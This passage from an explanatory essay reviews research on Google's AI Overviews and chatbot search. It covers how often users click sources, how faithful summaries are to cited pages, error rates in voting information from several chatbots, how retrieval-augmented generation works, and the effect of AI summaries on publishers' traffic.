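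Nayak replied in The Atlantic that snippets are "usually an invitation to learn more" and that Google has "no desire to keep people on Google". He called it a fallacy that people want a single fact and then leave, though he accepted that some would look at an SGE answer only superficially. Nobody in the article offered figures. Nyce noted that if Nayak is right and people follow links from snippets, spammers have a good reason to flood the web with AI-written pages to compete for that spot.

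### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* provided good figures in 2025. Pew, an American research organisation, used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. In April, the researchers reran the searches and found that 18 percent produced an AI summary. They then looked at what each person had done after searching.

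People clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. Because that figure measures visits rather than people, it is consistent with everyone opening one source for every hundred summaries. People ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

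These figures do not prove that the summaries caused the difference. Google is more likely to show a summary when the search is a question, and questions may need fewer clicks anyway. Pew's researchers tested this explanation in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), and the gap remained after they allowed for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. The gap seems to narrow for longer queries. Their coefficients imply that a summary goes with about 50% lower odds of a click on a one- or two-word search, but only about 25% lower odds on an eight-word question like Nyce's about Kenya, though the second estimate is imprecise.

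A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives better evidence of cause. It followed 1,000 users for two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, summarising the results in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), write that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent, increased searches without a click by 33 percent, and left users no more satisfied.

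So AI summaries discourage clicking, and they are a weak invitation to click, since people accept it only once in a hundred visits. In fairness to Nayak, he was talking about snippets, and Pew did not separate pages with snippets from other pages.

### What a missing click means

Not clicking doesn't mean a reader believed the answer, because some readers ignore it, already know it, or check it by searching again. In about two-thirds of all the searches Pew studied, people either kept using Google or left for a site that wasn't in the results, and some of them were probably checking. Clicking doesn't prove that someone is checking either, because people also click to buy something or to read more.

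Search researchers call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves a results page without clicking because the page has already given them what they wanted. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking model in which clicks improved while the predicted rate of good abandonment fell. But satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because someone wrongly told that no African country begins with K may leave as satisfied as someone correctly told that Kenya does.

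Experiments on belief are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. People evidently absorb some of what they read, although true statements can change attitudes too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared chatbots with internet search during one country's election and concluded that AI models "do not yet appear to be driving belief in misinformation". It tested only a handful of models in short sessions. People who open a chatbot have also chosen to consult an AI, whereas AI Overviews appear without a request. Xu and colleagues suspect that many readers do not realise a machine wrote them.

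In June 2026, The Center Square's *Poll* found that 57 percent of American voters said they had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. Diakopoulos would presumably have said the same, but he still started reading.

A direct test would show some people a false AI answer and others a true one, record who opened the sources, and ask everyone what they believed. None of these studies did all three, so Shah's claim about clicks is well supported, but the claim about belief is much less so.

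### How often there is something to catch

Skipping the check does little harm if the answers are nearly always right. How often people see the answers also matters. In 2026, Xu and colleagues estimated that AI Overviews appear for 13.7 percent of queries, while Grossman, Smith and colleagues put the figure at 51.5 percent in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). Most of the gap comes from the choice of queries. Xu and colleagues used 55,393 trending searches, more than half of them about sport, and when Grossman and colleagues tried trending searches, their figure fell to 8.1 percent. The higher number is the better guide to everyday use because it comes from 5,000 queries that real users had typed, though it covers only two days in December 2025 and a simulated phone in Newark, New Jersey.

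Grossman and colleagues also tested 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the AI Overviews favored one side in their opening lines. Shah had made a similar complaint about pages that present a response as "Here's the answer" when the question has no settled answer.

They did not measure how often the answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues came closer by using a language model to split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages the Overview cited. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed. The cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. They did not mention 7.0 percent, contradicted 2.7 percent, and disagreed with one another about 1.4 percent. A typical Overview contains about a dozen claims, so the cited pages supported every claim in only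 42 percent of Overviews.

The 11 percent figure probably overstates how many claims were unfaithful to their sources. The researchers could not read cited pages on social media, and the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent if those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have covered. Weather forecasts also changed before the crawler reached them. The figure doesn't measure how many claims were false, since a claim can match its source and still be wrong.

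For health, the cited pages supported 94.8 percent of claims, far above the 56.7 percent that Agnoli and colleagues estimated in September. But Xu and colleagues had only 74 Overviews on health, all from trending searches, while the September study used thousands of long, detailed questions. The lower figure is probably more relevant to someone who types a paragraph about a worrying symptom.

Voting rules allow a more direct test of accuracy because a registration deadline has one right answer. They are also hard to get right, since deadlines and polling places vary by state, county and even precinct, and change with each election, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven AI tools, including AI Overviews, for the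 nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reported that in October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each tool answered the same number of questions, the other four, which include both of Google's AI search features, averaged roughly 7 percent. Anthropic objected that the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the work, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two versions and found similar results.

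The choice of questions affects these rates as much as it affects how often AI Overviews appear. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of the news coverage, reports that the same October test found an error rate of only 5.1 percent across all voter questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May, researchers at Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections.

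People also make mistakes when they use ordinary search. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge online information, said that a teacher whose students did that well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic". Even with a noticeable error rate, AI answers may be more accurate than what many people would have concluded from a page of links, though the links at least show them that sources disagree.

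### What the experts proposed

The experts Nyce interviewed did not want to leave all the checking to readers. They suggested that companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), publish how accurate their chatbots' answers are, open their tools to outside researchers, and add more human review.

Google clearly uses RAG or something very like it. According to Xu and colleagues, a custom Gemini model works alongside Google's ranking system and writes AI Overviews from the retrieved pages. A typical RAG system divides documents into passages, scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, and puts the best matches into the model's prompt. This makes the model much more likely to repeat an answer found in those passages, whether right or wrong, because the basic procedure scores passages for relevance and doesn't check whether they are true.

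Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua", and the AI Overview gave Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had him winning. No accurate page could name a winner yet, so the joke was the closest match to the question, much as ChatGPT's sentence about Kenya had been. A reader who opened the other sources would have had good reason to doubt the answer.

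Restricting the system to reputable pages would prevent some of these mistakes but not all. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited pages had little to do with whether the Overview represented them faithfully.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues were still calling for Google to publish performance targets for each subject and give auditors a proper way to collect data. Without such access, they had built a crawler that posed as an ordinary Mac user, typed each query one character at a time with random pauses, and tried again up to 20 times when Google asked it to prove it was human. The crawler produced a 40-day record from one location in Virginia, while Google could collect better data in an afternoon.

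Human review has the least clear record. Nyce reported that in October 2023 Google had cut at least 40 jobs in its news division, from a team that had worked with fact-checking organisations. She wrote that this "certainly suggests" Google was not investing more in those partnerships. "Certainly" is too strong, because she also wrote that nobody outside Google knew exactly who had been cut, and Google said the cuts had no effect on its work against misinformation. Google later removed AI Overviews from some health searches, which was a form of human oversight, but it did so after a newspaper had checked the answers.

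Google could measure the accuracy of its answers by checking a sample. Graders who checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers could estimate a 10 percent error rate to within about two percentage points, whether Google had written a million answers that day or a billion. The scale of search, which Nayak raised, makes it hard to review every answer, but it is no reason to withhold the figures Diakopoulos asked for.

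### The pages that people no longer open

RAG also depends on people continuing to write accurate pages. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and those pages earn money only when people visit. They also cite another team's estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent, and describe the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic. Google argues that AI summaries instead create new opportunities for people to connect with websites, according to Muscat (2025), in *STUDY*.

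Nyce had worried that people would flood the web with AI-written text to get clicks. Fewer clicks make that less rewarding, but they also make honest work less rewarding, and a page that a chatbot wrote for almost nothing needs far fewer visitors to cover its cost than one that took a reporter a week.
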